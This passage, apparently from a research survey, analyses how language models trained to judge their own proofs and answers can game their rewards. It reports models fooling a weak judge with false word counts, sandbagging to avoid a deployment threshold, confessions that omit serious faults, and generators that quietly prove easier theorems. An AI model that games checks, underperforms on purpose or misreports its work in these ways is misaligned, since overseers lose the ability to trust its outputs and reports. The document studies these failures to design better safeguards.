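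A verifier trained mostly on wrong solutions can learn to reject everything, even if correct verdicts of either kind earn the same reward. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write a critique of a mathematical solution and end with "True" or "False". The model earned a reward if this verdict matched the correctness of the solution's final answer. When about 75% of the solutions were wrong, always answering "False" earned about 0.75 on average, and the model quickly moved towards doing so. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions lowered that average to 0.50 and solved the problem.

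Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, came closer to self-grading by training a model to judge its own answers. The model had no answer key, so it solved each problem many times and treated the most common answer as correct. It then practiced judging equal numbers of solutions with that answer and solutions with the rarest one. In a comparison system without this balance, a small Llama model came to reject nearly all of its answers, right or wrong. The system asked for a revision after each rejection, so the model also kept replacing correct answers. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero, and accuracy on first attempts also collapsed.

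The comparison system also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of balance. Still, the balanced version shows that a model can learn to reject its own errors without rejecting everything. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the share of wrong majority answers that the model filtered out rose from 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of the right ones.

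Balancing correct and incorrect proofs across a whole dataset isn't enough if some types of problem still have many more of one than the other. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a crude rule that grades a proof "incorrect" if the problem contains the word "triangle", "correct" if it contains three dashes in a row, and "incorrect" otherwise. The rule was highly accurate on the data, partly because language models so often get geometry proofs wrong. A verifier could learn the same shortcut without reading the proofs. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains a model to check scientific answers, balances right and wrong examples for the same reason.

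Balancing correct and flawed proofs is harder in self-grading because the generator produces the examples. If 15% of its proofs are correct, a developer could multiply the self-assessment reward by about 3.3 for correct proofs and 0.59 for wrong ones. Calling every proof flawed would then earn the same average reward as calling every proof correct. But the few proofs the verifier accepts would weigh heavily in training, including those it accepts by mistake. And if the generator never proves a theorem, there are no correct proofs of it to balance the wrong ones.

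Uniform verdicts also have causes other than imbalance. Dash and colleagues attribute their self-judging model's leniency partly to overconfidence, which is most likely on the kind of answer the model writes most easily.

### Requiring evidence for a claimed flaw

A more direct way to discourage a model from calling everything flawed is to base very little of the reward on the claim and most of it on the evidence. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, did this with a 35-billion-parameter model that judges competition programs and can run its own tests. In their training data, 85% of the programs were faulty. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model almost stopped testing, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to below one. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

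Under the new reward, correctly calling a program faulty earns only 0.05. The model earns another 0.05 if its code for generating a counterexample runs, 0.10 if the input it generates is legal, 0.75 if that input breaks the program, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. Recognizing a correct program earns 1. A model that called everything faulty without evidence would average 0.85 under the old reward and about 0.04 under the new one. If it also gave an input that is legal but doesn't break the program with each verdict, its average would rise to only about 0.17.

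After training, the model found a working counterexample for 63% of faulty programs, up from 41%. On a test set with both correct and faulty programs, 87% of its verdicts were right, up from 71%. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the model's diagnoses and still found 65 wrong, including 37 false accusations in which the model had reported a bug in a program with full marks and had no working counterexample.

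Deng and colleagues also tried an extra penalty for accepting faulty programs. They left it out because, on hard problems, the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 77% to 63%. Rewarding the model too much for finding flaws had much the same side effect.

For written proofs, the location of the error is a weaker form of evidence. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to label each step of a proof as correct or incorrect. When a proof contains an error, 70% of the reward comes from the share of correct steps labeled correctly multiplied by the share of incorrect steps labeled correctly. The rest comes from the overall verdict. If only the last two of six steps are wrong, a verifier that flags just the sixth step earns 0.65, one that flags every step earns 0.30, and one that flags nothing earns 0.

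This protects better against a model that flags every step than against one that approves every step. About 40% of the proofs in the data contain an error. On that mix, flagging every step would earn an average reward of about 0.12, or somewhat more if some proofs go wrong at the first step. Approving every step would average 0.60, because every fully correct proof earns the full reward.

Some flaws in a proof can be shown with a counterexample. If a proof claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n, the generator can give n = 40, where the value is 41², and a simple program can confirm it. But the most common error in the LeanPRM data is an unjustified assumption, and an unjustified step can still be true, in which case it has no counterexample.

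Even a formal checker can flag sound steps as flawed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues derived their labels from paired proofs in Lean, where a step may fail because of how the model wrote it in Lean rather than because the mathematics is wrong. When they had Claude Opus 5 review 30 steps labeled as unjustified assumptions, it judged 13 sound. The evidence for a gap has to be an argument, and a learned grader such as DeepSeek's meta-verifier still has to decide whether that argument is right.

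## Rewarding the confession separately: OpenAI's experiment

DeepSeek's combined reward lets a proof generator earn some reward for a bad proof by describing its faults. In December 2025, OpenAI published an experiment that rewarded a model's answer and its account of the answer's faults separately. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer a request and then write a report on the answer's shortcomings, called a *confession*. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admitted changed the reward for the answer. The same separation would remove a proof generator's main reason to fail on purpose, though the requests in this experiment were not proof problems.

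### How the training works

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers the user as usual. It then receives a system message, which is an instruction from the developer, to write a report that lists every explicit or implicit instruction the answer should have followed, analyzes whether the answer followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or judgment calls. A separate model, the judge, scores the report for completeness and accuracy without an answer key.

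*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the ML Safety Newsletter's summary of a paper by Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, reports that confession training replaced ordinary task training 25% of the time.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the confession to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. Unlike a real offender, the model keeps the reward it got for the bad answer and gets a second one for reporting it.

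### What separate rewards change

Suppose a proof generator writes four wrong proofs of a theorem and gives a sound confession for only one of them. Under DeepSeek's combined reward, the answer with the sound confession earns the most, so training reinforces all of it, including the wrong proof. With separate rewards, all four proofs earn 0, so training favors none of them but still reinforces the sound confession.

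A deliberate failure then never earns more than a serious attempt, because a failed proof earns 0. Serious attempts earn something whenever they succeed, even if many of them run over the length limit. Under the combined reward, these overruns could make deliberate failure the better choice on hard problems.

Separate rewards also correct the training signal for false confessions. In the earlier example, a generator confesses to a fatal flaw in all four of its proofs, although one is correct. Its confessions about the three wrong proofs are accurate. The table shows the push GRPO gives each part after dividing by the standard deviation.

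| Reward | Part of the answer | Correct proof | Each wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Proof and confession | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Separate | Proof | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Separate | Confession | −1.73 | +0.58 |

The combined reward reinforces the one false confession and discourages the three sound ones, because it reinforces or discourages each confession together with its proof. Separate rewards discourage the false confession and reinforce the sound ones.

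This works only if training never applies the confession's reward to the answer's tokens, as was the case in OpenAI's training. Otherwise the model could again learn to write bad answers to make confessing easier.

Ma and colleagues tested the same principle with their separate rewards for reasoning and confidence. When they removed the separation, average accuracy on five mathematics test sets fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and the calibration error doubled from 0.128 to 0.258. On LiveCodeBench v5, the combined RLCR reward led to 26.7% of problems solved, compared with 31.4% for separate rewards and 32.0% for training on correctness alone. (Wang and colleagues, as mentioned, found no such gain over RLCR on mathematics.)

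### How often the model confessed, and how often falsely

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 11 of 12 tests, the trained model confessed at least half of the times it misbehaved. For five tests of hallucination (stating made-up facts), the article gives the share of all runs with each outcome.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
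| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four shares add up to only 95.3%. Based on these figures, the model failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed in about 21% of the runs without one. It wasn't confessing every time, but it tended to err by confessing too much.

OpenAI reports that, on average across all its tests, the model misbehaved and didn't confess in 4.4% of runs. That average includes runs without misbehavior, so the model must have failed to confess in more than 4.4% of the runs where it misbehaved.

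Rewarding the confession separately doesn't by itself discourage a model from always confessing. When fewer than half of its answers are good, always confessing still earns more than always claiming success, as it does under DeepSeek's formula.

How readily a model should report a doubtful fault depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose the judge deducts F for a false fault and M for a missed one. Reporting a suspected fault then raises the expected score if the chance that it is real exceeds F/(F + M). With equal deductions, the threshold is 50%. If the deduction for a missed fault is nine times as large, the threshold is 10%, and the model should report many faults that probably don't exist. If there is no deduction for false faults, it should report every fault it can think of.

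In the online discussion of their essay, OpenAI's Barak, Wu and colleagues wrote that they were shaping the reward to heavily penalize any confession that leaves out tampering or a judgment call. This suits a developer who wants to hear about every possible problem, but a mathematician who has to check every reported gap in a proof might prefer a smaller penalty.

### Whether the truth is the easiest path

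Barak and colleagues argue that a model that can fool the judge of its answers usually won't fool the judge of its confessions, though it presumably could, because an honest confession is the easier way to earn the reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that properly passes the tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more. In its confession, the model can deny having cheated, which might again work half the time. It can also admit the trick and show how it worked, which earns more than denial if the judge confirms such admissions more than half the time.

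The OpenAI researchers add that a judge can check one named fault more easily than it can search an entire answer for faults. This advantage is greatest for blatant, deliberate cheating, because the model can report what it did and supply the evidence.

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write texts whose sentences had prescribed lengths, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by putting "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge detected fewer of the failed answers, but the model confessed to more of its failures, eventually to nearly all of them.

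Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the model had met the word counts, so confessing every time doesn't explain this result. It is less clear that the confession reward caused the improvement. OpenAI's researchers did not repeat this run without that reward, and a model might get better at recognizing a trick simply by practicing it.

The argument is weaker for faults that are hard for a judge to interpret. A commenter on the essay by Barak and colleagues imagined a subtle form of cheating that the judge has a 0.1% chance of detecting without a confession. If the model explains the cheating, the judge has a 5% chance of misinterpreting the explanation and marking the confession as inaccurate. The model would then earn more reward by confessing a few trivial faults and omitting the serious one. With these numbers, confessing the serious fault is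 the better strategy only if the penalty for a detected omission is more than fifty times the penalty for a misinterpreted confession.

The same discussion raised the problem of a false "this is fine", which a judge can check only by examining the whole answer.

Barak and colleagues replied that they were exploring the heavier penalty for omissions and judges with more computing time than the model they judge. They also argued that a model can rarely predict with certainty what a judge will miss, so admitting the fault is the safer choice. This argument works if the model can't reliably predict whether the judge will notice the fault, but not if it correctly predicts that the judge almost never will.

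Training made the model less likely to confess fully on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The model was told that OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the failed confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. They accept that confessions are currently better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it.

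Critics have also questioned whether the training improved honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed quite well when simply asked, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the failed confessions they examined, either before or after training. The training may instead have made the model more thorough. The researchers noticed that the judge tended to score longer confessions higher, and that false confessions rose slightly on some tests. Greater thoroughness would still be valuable in a proof generator, as long as the extra faults it reported were real.

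### One skill still affects the other

Separate rewards don't create separate models. The same weights produce the answer and the confession, so training one can change the other.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* shows how large this effect can be. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. The second copy received no reward for solving anything, but it solved almost as many problems as the first (38.4% against 38.9%). Its solutions were also shorter, averaging 1,152 tokens compared with the first copy's 4,458.

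The effect was less reliable in the other direction. The researchers tested how well models of three sizes could judge another model's solutions.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems made the largest model better at judging solutions, the mid-sized one worse, and barely affected the smallest. A developer therefore can't count on the proof reward to also teach a model to check its own work.

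The 7B model solved 40.3% of the problems when the researchers alternated between phases of training on solving and on judging. When they mixed both tasks into every step, it solved 37.2%, less than after training on solving alone.

In this experiment, learning to judge improved the solutions. But the researchers trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and dropped any problem on which every attempt failed. On theorems that a generator almost never proves, honest confession training would consist mostly of admitting failure. This could make the generator confess too readily, much as Bottman and Oblomkov's code models began reporting bugs even in correct programs when trained only on buggy ones. It might also change how the generator writes proofs, though separate rewards would not specifically favor bad proofs.

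### A replication with a small model

An independent researcher repeated the word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B, using a smaller model as the weak judge of the answers. For the confessions, a program counted the words and rewarded Qwen3-8B for correctly reporting whether each sentence had the right length. This version therefore didn't test whether the model would learn to fool a judge with its confessions.

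Over 100 training steps, the confessions became more honest, while only 3% to 10% of the answers met all the word counts. Always confessing failure would therefore have been right at least 90% of the time, so the overall verdicts provide little evidence of whether the model could recognize a good answer.

The model also never discovered the word-count trick by itself. The researcher had to tell it to put a count after every sentence, and it usually copied the target number. It may have done so out of confusion, so the replication is weak evidence about how a model confesses to deliberate deception.

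The replication gives better evidence of why confessions fail. Prompting untrained models to number every word before writing the confession eliminated most of the incorrect confessions. Larger models were more likely to count without being told. The models had made false reports mainly because they hadn't checked, and they reported the truth once they had worked it out.

The trained model also stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against it. But when the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it confessed only about 3% of its failures.

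### If the answer were a proof

To use separate rewards for proofs, a developer must first decide which tokens belong to the self-analysis. Shao and colleagues have their generator put the solution and the self-evaluation under separate headings, so a program could easily split the final text. But the generator's private reasoning comes before both, and if the self-assessment reward also trained that reasoning, the generator could learn to plan an easy failure there. OpenAI's procedure suggests a way to avoid this, because the model isn't told that it has to confess until it has finished the answer. A proof generator could likewise write its self-analysis in a second turn. It could then still earn the reward for a proof that used up the length limit.

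The judge should also read the self-analysis together with the proof. DeepSeek's formula instead compares the self-score with the score that the verifier gives the proof by itself, so the generator loses reward if it reports a fatal flaw that the verifier missed. Suppose the verifier finds a certain flaw 40% of the time when it reads the proof alone, but confirms it 80% of the time when the self-analysis points it out. (The gap is plausible, since Shao and colleagues observe that reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one.)

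| What the self-score has to match | Share of the self-assessment reward for reporting the flaw | Share for hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own score for the proof | At most 40% | 60% |
| The judgment of a verifier that has read the self-analysis | 80% | 60% |

The second design rewards honesty, but the proof keeps the reward it earned when the verifier missed the flaw. ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may stop working if developers use them to train away bad behavior, because the training would favor both models that behave well and models that hide bad behavior. Taking away the proof's reward after a confession would likewise favor proofs whose flaws the generator doesn't notice or doesn't report. It would be safer to add confirmed flaws to the training data for the next verifier, which DeepSeek already retrains in every round.

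Even with these changes, the argument that truth is the easiest path applies only to errors in a proof that the model knows it made. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions occurred because the model was confused or hadn't realized it had made a mistake. Most gaps in a serious proof probably have the same causes. In the replication, the model could find its mistakes by counting words, but a generator that misunderstands a lemma may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks the proof.

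## When the critic and the judge think alike: echoing the verifier

When a generator makes a mistake about a lemma, its verifier may make the same one. Both then give the flawed proof a 1, and the generator earns the full reward. Training can make the two more alike. A generator *echoes* its verifier when it writes the critique that the verifier would write or score highly, without working out what is wrong with the proof.

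### How close DeepSeek's generator is to its grader

Shao and colleagues start each generator as a copy of the latest verifier. From the second round on, they also start each new verifier from a model that combines the previous round's proof-checking and proof-writing skills. During the generator's training, the verifier also does the meta-verifier's job, so the same model scores the proof and checks whether the faults listed in the self-analysis are real. A single error by that model can therefore distort the scores for both the proof and the self-analysis.

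The generator's prompt also contains the verifier's scoring rubric, and its self-analysis must have the same format as the verifier's critiques, down to the opening phrase. Shao and colleagues did this so that the generator could improve its proofs by reasoning about its reward function. But the rubric also helps the generator predict the verifier's criticisms. For example, the rubric rules out a score of 1 for any proof that relies on a result from a paper without proving it, so the generator can always safely criticize an unproved citation.

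Keeping the two roles in separate conversations doesn't remove shared habits. In an early version of *QED*, the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own work, though the paper gives no figures for this. The finished system did much better. GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs and also checked them, in several specialized stages and without seeing the reasoning behind them. It accepted 17, and human experts agreed with all 17 verdicts. That is encouraging, but a checker whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of making no mistake in 17 acceptances. More importantly, nobody had trained the prover to satisfy this checker.

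### Two critiques of one flawed proof

Suppose a generator tries to prove an inequality and, at a crucial step, subtracts one true inequality from another. This isn't valid. For example, 5 ≤ 6 and 1 ≤ 4 are both true, but subtracting the second from the first gives 4 ≤ 2. The proof also cites a theorem without proving it and skips a simple special case, two smaller faults that this verifier usually marks down.

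One possible self-analysis identifies the subtraction and gives the proof 0. Another lists the two omissions but not the subtraction, and gives the proof 0.5. All the faults they list are real, so we assume that the meta-verifier fully accepts both analyses. DeepSeek's formula then gives these total rewards.

| What the verifier does | Names the fatal step, self-score 0 | Lists the omissions, self-score 0.5 |
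|---|---|---|
| Finds the fatal step, gives 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Sees only the omissions, gives 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The accurate critique earns more on average only if the verifier finds the fatal step more than half the time. If the verifier misses the step and then, acting as meta-verifier, also rejects the correct explanation of it, the accurate critique earns only 0.38. The verifier would then have to find the step more than two thirds of the time for the accurate critique to earn more on average.

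The second critique, which lists omissions, could earn even more. The rubric also gives 0 to proofs with "severe omissions". If the critique called the omissions severe and gave the proof 0, and the meta-verifier accepted this, it would earn the full 0.24 whenever the verifier found the subtraction. The self-score would be right even though the critique based it on the omissions instead of the subtraction.

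Proof graders often reject invalid proofs without properly explaining the error. When Kong and colleagues counted only rejections that came with a proper explanation, GPT-5.5's rejection rate for invalid proofs fell from 73% to 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections were inadequately explained. Across all eleven models, the rate fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

The generator can earn the reward for the second critique without detecting the error in the subtraction. If it has inherited the verifier's habits, it will list the omissions because it has learned to write that kind of critique. A mathematician who trusted the critique would add the citation and the special case and still have an invalid proof.

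### Evidence that critiques adapt to a judge

No one appears to have published a measurement of this echoing for proofs. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the generator and the verifier name the same faults, or whether the overlap grows during training. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case that closely resembles echoing. A language model reviewed contract clauses and explained its findings, and a judge model compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms and sometimes failed sound explanations that lacked them. An automatic optimizer repeatedly rewrote the reviewing model's instructions to raise its score, and the new instructions made the model begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed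 rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model got no better at identifying defects. These test sets had fewer than twenty cases each, and the optimizer changed only the prompt, not the model's weights.

Critics can also learn to exploit a reward for matching human critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers and explain which was better. They first rewarded each critique for the share of the human reviewer's points it included, and the models learned to make too many points. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalizes unnecessary points. Late in training, the models repeated the same points, and their verdicts got worse while the reward for their critiques rose.

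The most detailed study, Yue and Vance's *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), is about factual questions. They trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer a question or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. In one setup, a strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training on 750 questions, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It hadn't forgotten them, since it named 94% of these capitals correctly when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

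To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and left the rest alone. With a grader about as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when all twelve verdicts were favorable and 90% when all were unfavorable. At the strict setting, it also refused between 62% and 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

When a judge accepted a particular wrong answer, the model mostly memorized it for that question alone. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the model also wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. If proofs behave similarly, a generator would pick up its verifier's general tendencies, such as strictness toward a certain kind of argument, more readily than the verifier's correct judgments about particular proofs. The generator might then report faults in sound arguments of that kind,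 or overlook faults in a kind that the verifier judges too leniently.

### A model that learned to approve its own answers

The generator and the judge are most alike when they are the same model. In the Soft-SVeRL experiment by Dash and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers came to approve almost everything. Another model had first turned each instruction into a checklist. A request to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel" might become a checklist of three items. The 7-billion-parameter model voted "yes" or "no" on each item several times, and its reward rose with the number of items it judged satisfied.

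Dash and colleagues blame both the model's overconfidence about its own kind of answer and the shared weights. The same weights produce both the answers and the votes, and the reward doesn't distinguish better answers from more lenient votes, so a training step can raise it through either one.

Their runs with different judges help to separate these causes. One judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, which had the same biases but which training couldn't change. With this judge, the score on an independent test didn't collapse, which suggests that the shared weights were the main cause of the collapse, although the frozen run was shorter. The model also learned nothing useful from the frozen copy, whereas training with even the smaller of two outside judges, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, raised the score from 73.9% to 82.4%. Shared biases could explain this difference, but so could the copy's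 lack of skill, since the outside judges were much stronger models.

Dash and colleagues tried several combinations of their safeguards: labeled examples, the model's own clear verdicts, repeated votes, and a penalty for approving failed answers. They counted a verdict as clear if at least 75% or at most 37.5% of the votes were "yes". The table shows the scores of different versions after 100 steps.

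| Safeguards | Score |
|---|---|
| Labeled examples, three votes per item, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Labeled examples, three votes, weak penalty | 75.6% |
| The same with the model's own clear verdicts added | 76.3% |
| The same with eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

Dash and colleagues think the strong penalty also suppressed deserved "yes" votes. Each change raised the score by less than one point on a test of 541 prompts, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. All four versions used labeled examples and ran for far fewer than the 400 steps of the collapsed run, so we can't conclude from these results whether a model could safely judge itself without labels or for longer.

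DeepSeek avoids the direct form of this problem because the generator's reward doesn't update the verifier. But the next verifier inherits from the generator, so leniency the generator learns in one round could carry over to the verifier in the next. Fresh labels for the verifier should counteract this to the extent that they are independent of the earlier models' mistakes.

### Accuracy that fell while the reward rose

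Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, got much better results from self-judging, at least at first. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on grade-school word problems. After each solution, the same model was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the true answers. A model that starts at 30% can probably learn more from a mediocre judge than one that already scores 74%, as in Soft-SVeRL.

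When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer excessively. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they read.

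Freezing the judge didn't reliably solve this. Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two frozen judges from other model families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, so a generator can mislead a judge it can't change. Rentschler and Roberts also averaged the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

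Giving the judge the correct answers to some of the problems did help. Accuracy remained stable throughout the extended training when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these few problems anchor the judge's standard for correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also contribute. Suppose a judge given the answer assigns "Yes" a probability of 99% for a right solution and 0.1% for a wrong one. The two rewards differ by about 6.9. On a problem without a visible answer, a stock phrase that raises the probability from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the reward. One problem with a visible answer would then outweigh about seventy problems without one.

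The judge's instructions also affect what the generator learns. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the generator the correct answer along with each problem during training and a random answer during testing. Models rewarded for correctness tended to argue for the random answer. A model whose judge was instead told to assess whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer solved over 80% of the test problems.

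### Comparing the countermeasures

An unrelated judge helps most if it is also strong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model learned to answer medical and scientific questions, and a frozen OpenAI model checked its answers against a rubric. At regular intervals, three stronger judges from different developers rechecked the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit.

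On medical questions, the share of new credits that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The weak checker gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but both made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit for meeting only part of a requirement, for claims the answer only implied, and for on-topic content that didn't make the required point. If a meta-verifier makes the third kind of mistake, a self-analysis could pass by mentioning the right lemma while misdescribing what is wrong with it.

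Adding more judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. When Yue and Vance replaced their single judge with a majority vote of five, the panel still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states. The two trained models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

A meta-verifier protects against invented faults, but it is less reliable when it has no expert critique to compare against. On a set of 49 critiques, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly by itself and 92% when it could compare their main points with those in a human's critique. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. For critiques of proofs, Kong and colleagues report that a model that compared each critique with an expert's analysis agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has no such analysis for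 the generator's new proofs.

Comparing critiques with expert analyses would also expose the critique that lists only omissions. Kong and colleagues rewarded their verifier for agreeing with such analyses. Their experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, because machine-written proofs often contain small slips before the error that invalidates them. In the example above, the expert would have marked the subtraction as fatal, so a critique that left it out would receive a lower reward even if all its complaints were true.

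Expert grades can make the reward for the accurate critique higher than the reward for the list of omissions, but probably not at the 1% level that was almost enough in the word-problem experiment. Suppose an expert's grade replaces the verifier's for some proofs, and the expert always catches the subtraction. The accurate critique then gets the higher reward only if the expert and the verifier together catch the subtraction at least half the time.

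| Verifier's chance of catching the fatal step | Share of proofs that need an expert grade |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 49% | 2% |

Labels might help more if developers used them to retrain the verifier, because a corrected verifier grades every proof better. The choice of proofs to label also matters. In Yue and Vance's experiment, twelve of 750 verdicts determined how the model treated a whole category of questions. Labeling a random sample of proofs might therefore help less than finding the kinds of argument on which experts and the verifier disagree, and labeling more proofs of those kinds.

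Another safeguard would be to test whether repairing the named faults makes the proof valid. A separate model would get the proof and the critique, fix only the faults that the critique names, and submit the result for a new grade. Repairing the omissions in the example would leave the invalid subtraction in place. To produce training data, Kong and colleagues had models revise flawed proofs according to experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that two strong models accepted. But they didn't use successful repair as a reward for critiques.

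Rewarding a critique when it leads to a successful repair would have two weaknesses. If the verifier that missed the subtraction also graded the repaired proof, it would miss the subtraction again and reward the wrong critique. And some fatal errors can't be repaired because the whole approach fails, so an accurate critique of such a proof would get no reward.

It may also be harder to train a critic by rewarding it for its effect on a later judge than by rewarding it for being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared these two rewards for a critic that assessed another model's solutions to problems with known answers. A critic rewarded for classifying the solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing a judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too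 hard to change.

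## Easy-to-grade work: altered problems, padding and favoured styles

A generator can make its self-scores more accurate by writing proofs whose scores are easier to predict, without getting better at judging proofs. The extreme case is an obviously worthless answer, like the empty programs that V1 guards against. Milder cases are harder to notice because the work looks respectable.

### When the less reliable style earns more

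Suppose a generator can prove theorems in two styles. In the first, it looks for short, clever arguments. These are right 60% of the time, but the generator can't tell which ones, so it gives every proof a score of 1 and correctly predicts the verifier's score 60% of the time. In the second, it works through long calculations. Only 52% of these proofs are right, but a failed calculation is usually easy to recognize, so the generator correctly predicts the verifier's score 95% of the time.

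The table uses the weights that Shao and colleagues chose for DeepSeekMath-V2. It assumes that the verifier gives only 0 or 1 and that the meta-verifier accepts every self-analysis.

| Style | Proof reward | Self-assessment reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short arguments | 0.76 × 0.60 = 0.456 | 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.144 | 0.600 |
| Long calculations | 0.76 × 0.52 = 0.395 | 0.24 × 0.95 = 0.228 | 0.623 |

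The generator gets more reward from the style that produces fewer correct proofs. With these weights, correctly predicting one more verdict adds about a third as much reward as producing one more correct proof. The less accurate style would keep its advantage as long as at least 49% of its proofs were correct.

The generator would give up at most about 16 percentage points of correct proofs for more predictable verdicts, because even if it can't judge its proofs at all, it can predict at least half of the verdicts by always giving the more common score. If it could predict every verdict in both styles, it would choose the more reliable style.

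A proper scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive. Under the RLCR reward, the first style would earn 0.36 on average with an honest confidence of 60%, while the second would earn 0.47 with honest confidences of 95% and 5%. (The RLCR theorem compares individual answers whose chances the model can already work out, not styles of answering.)

A verdict can also be predictable for good reasons. A proof that spells out its steps is easier for a mathematician to check, and a generator that learns to write such proofs may make fewer mistakes. Predictability is harmful when the generator achieves it by switching to an easier problem, adding unnecessary material or adopting a style that the verifier favors.

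Researchers have observed altered problems, padding and favoured styles, but not in systems that rewarded a model for grading its own work. The claim that a self-assessment reward would encourage them further is an inference from how the reward is calculated.

### Proving a slightly different theorem

*QED* describes silent changes to the problem, such as altering a quantifier, adding an assumption, weakening the conclusion or proving only a special case. An altered quantifier is especially easy to miss. For example, a model asked to show that one number bounds every function in a family might show only that each function has its own bound, which is much easier. The constant functions 1, 2, 3 and so on each have a bound, but no single number bounds them all.

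These observations come from coding agents that the QED researchers prompted to work on research-level problems, not from models in training, and the paper doesn't report how often the changes occurred. Similar changes happen on easier problems. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a project unrelated to QED, tested five models on 272 university-level proof problems. One problem covered all graphs, including infinite ones, but GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro both assumed that the graph was finite, and their arguments depended on that assumption. Experts gave each proof 0.25 out of 1.

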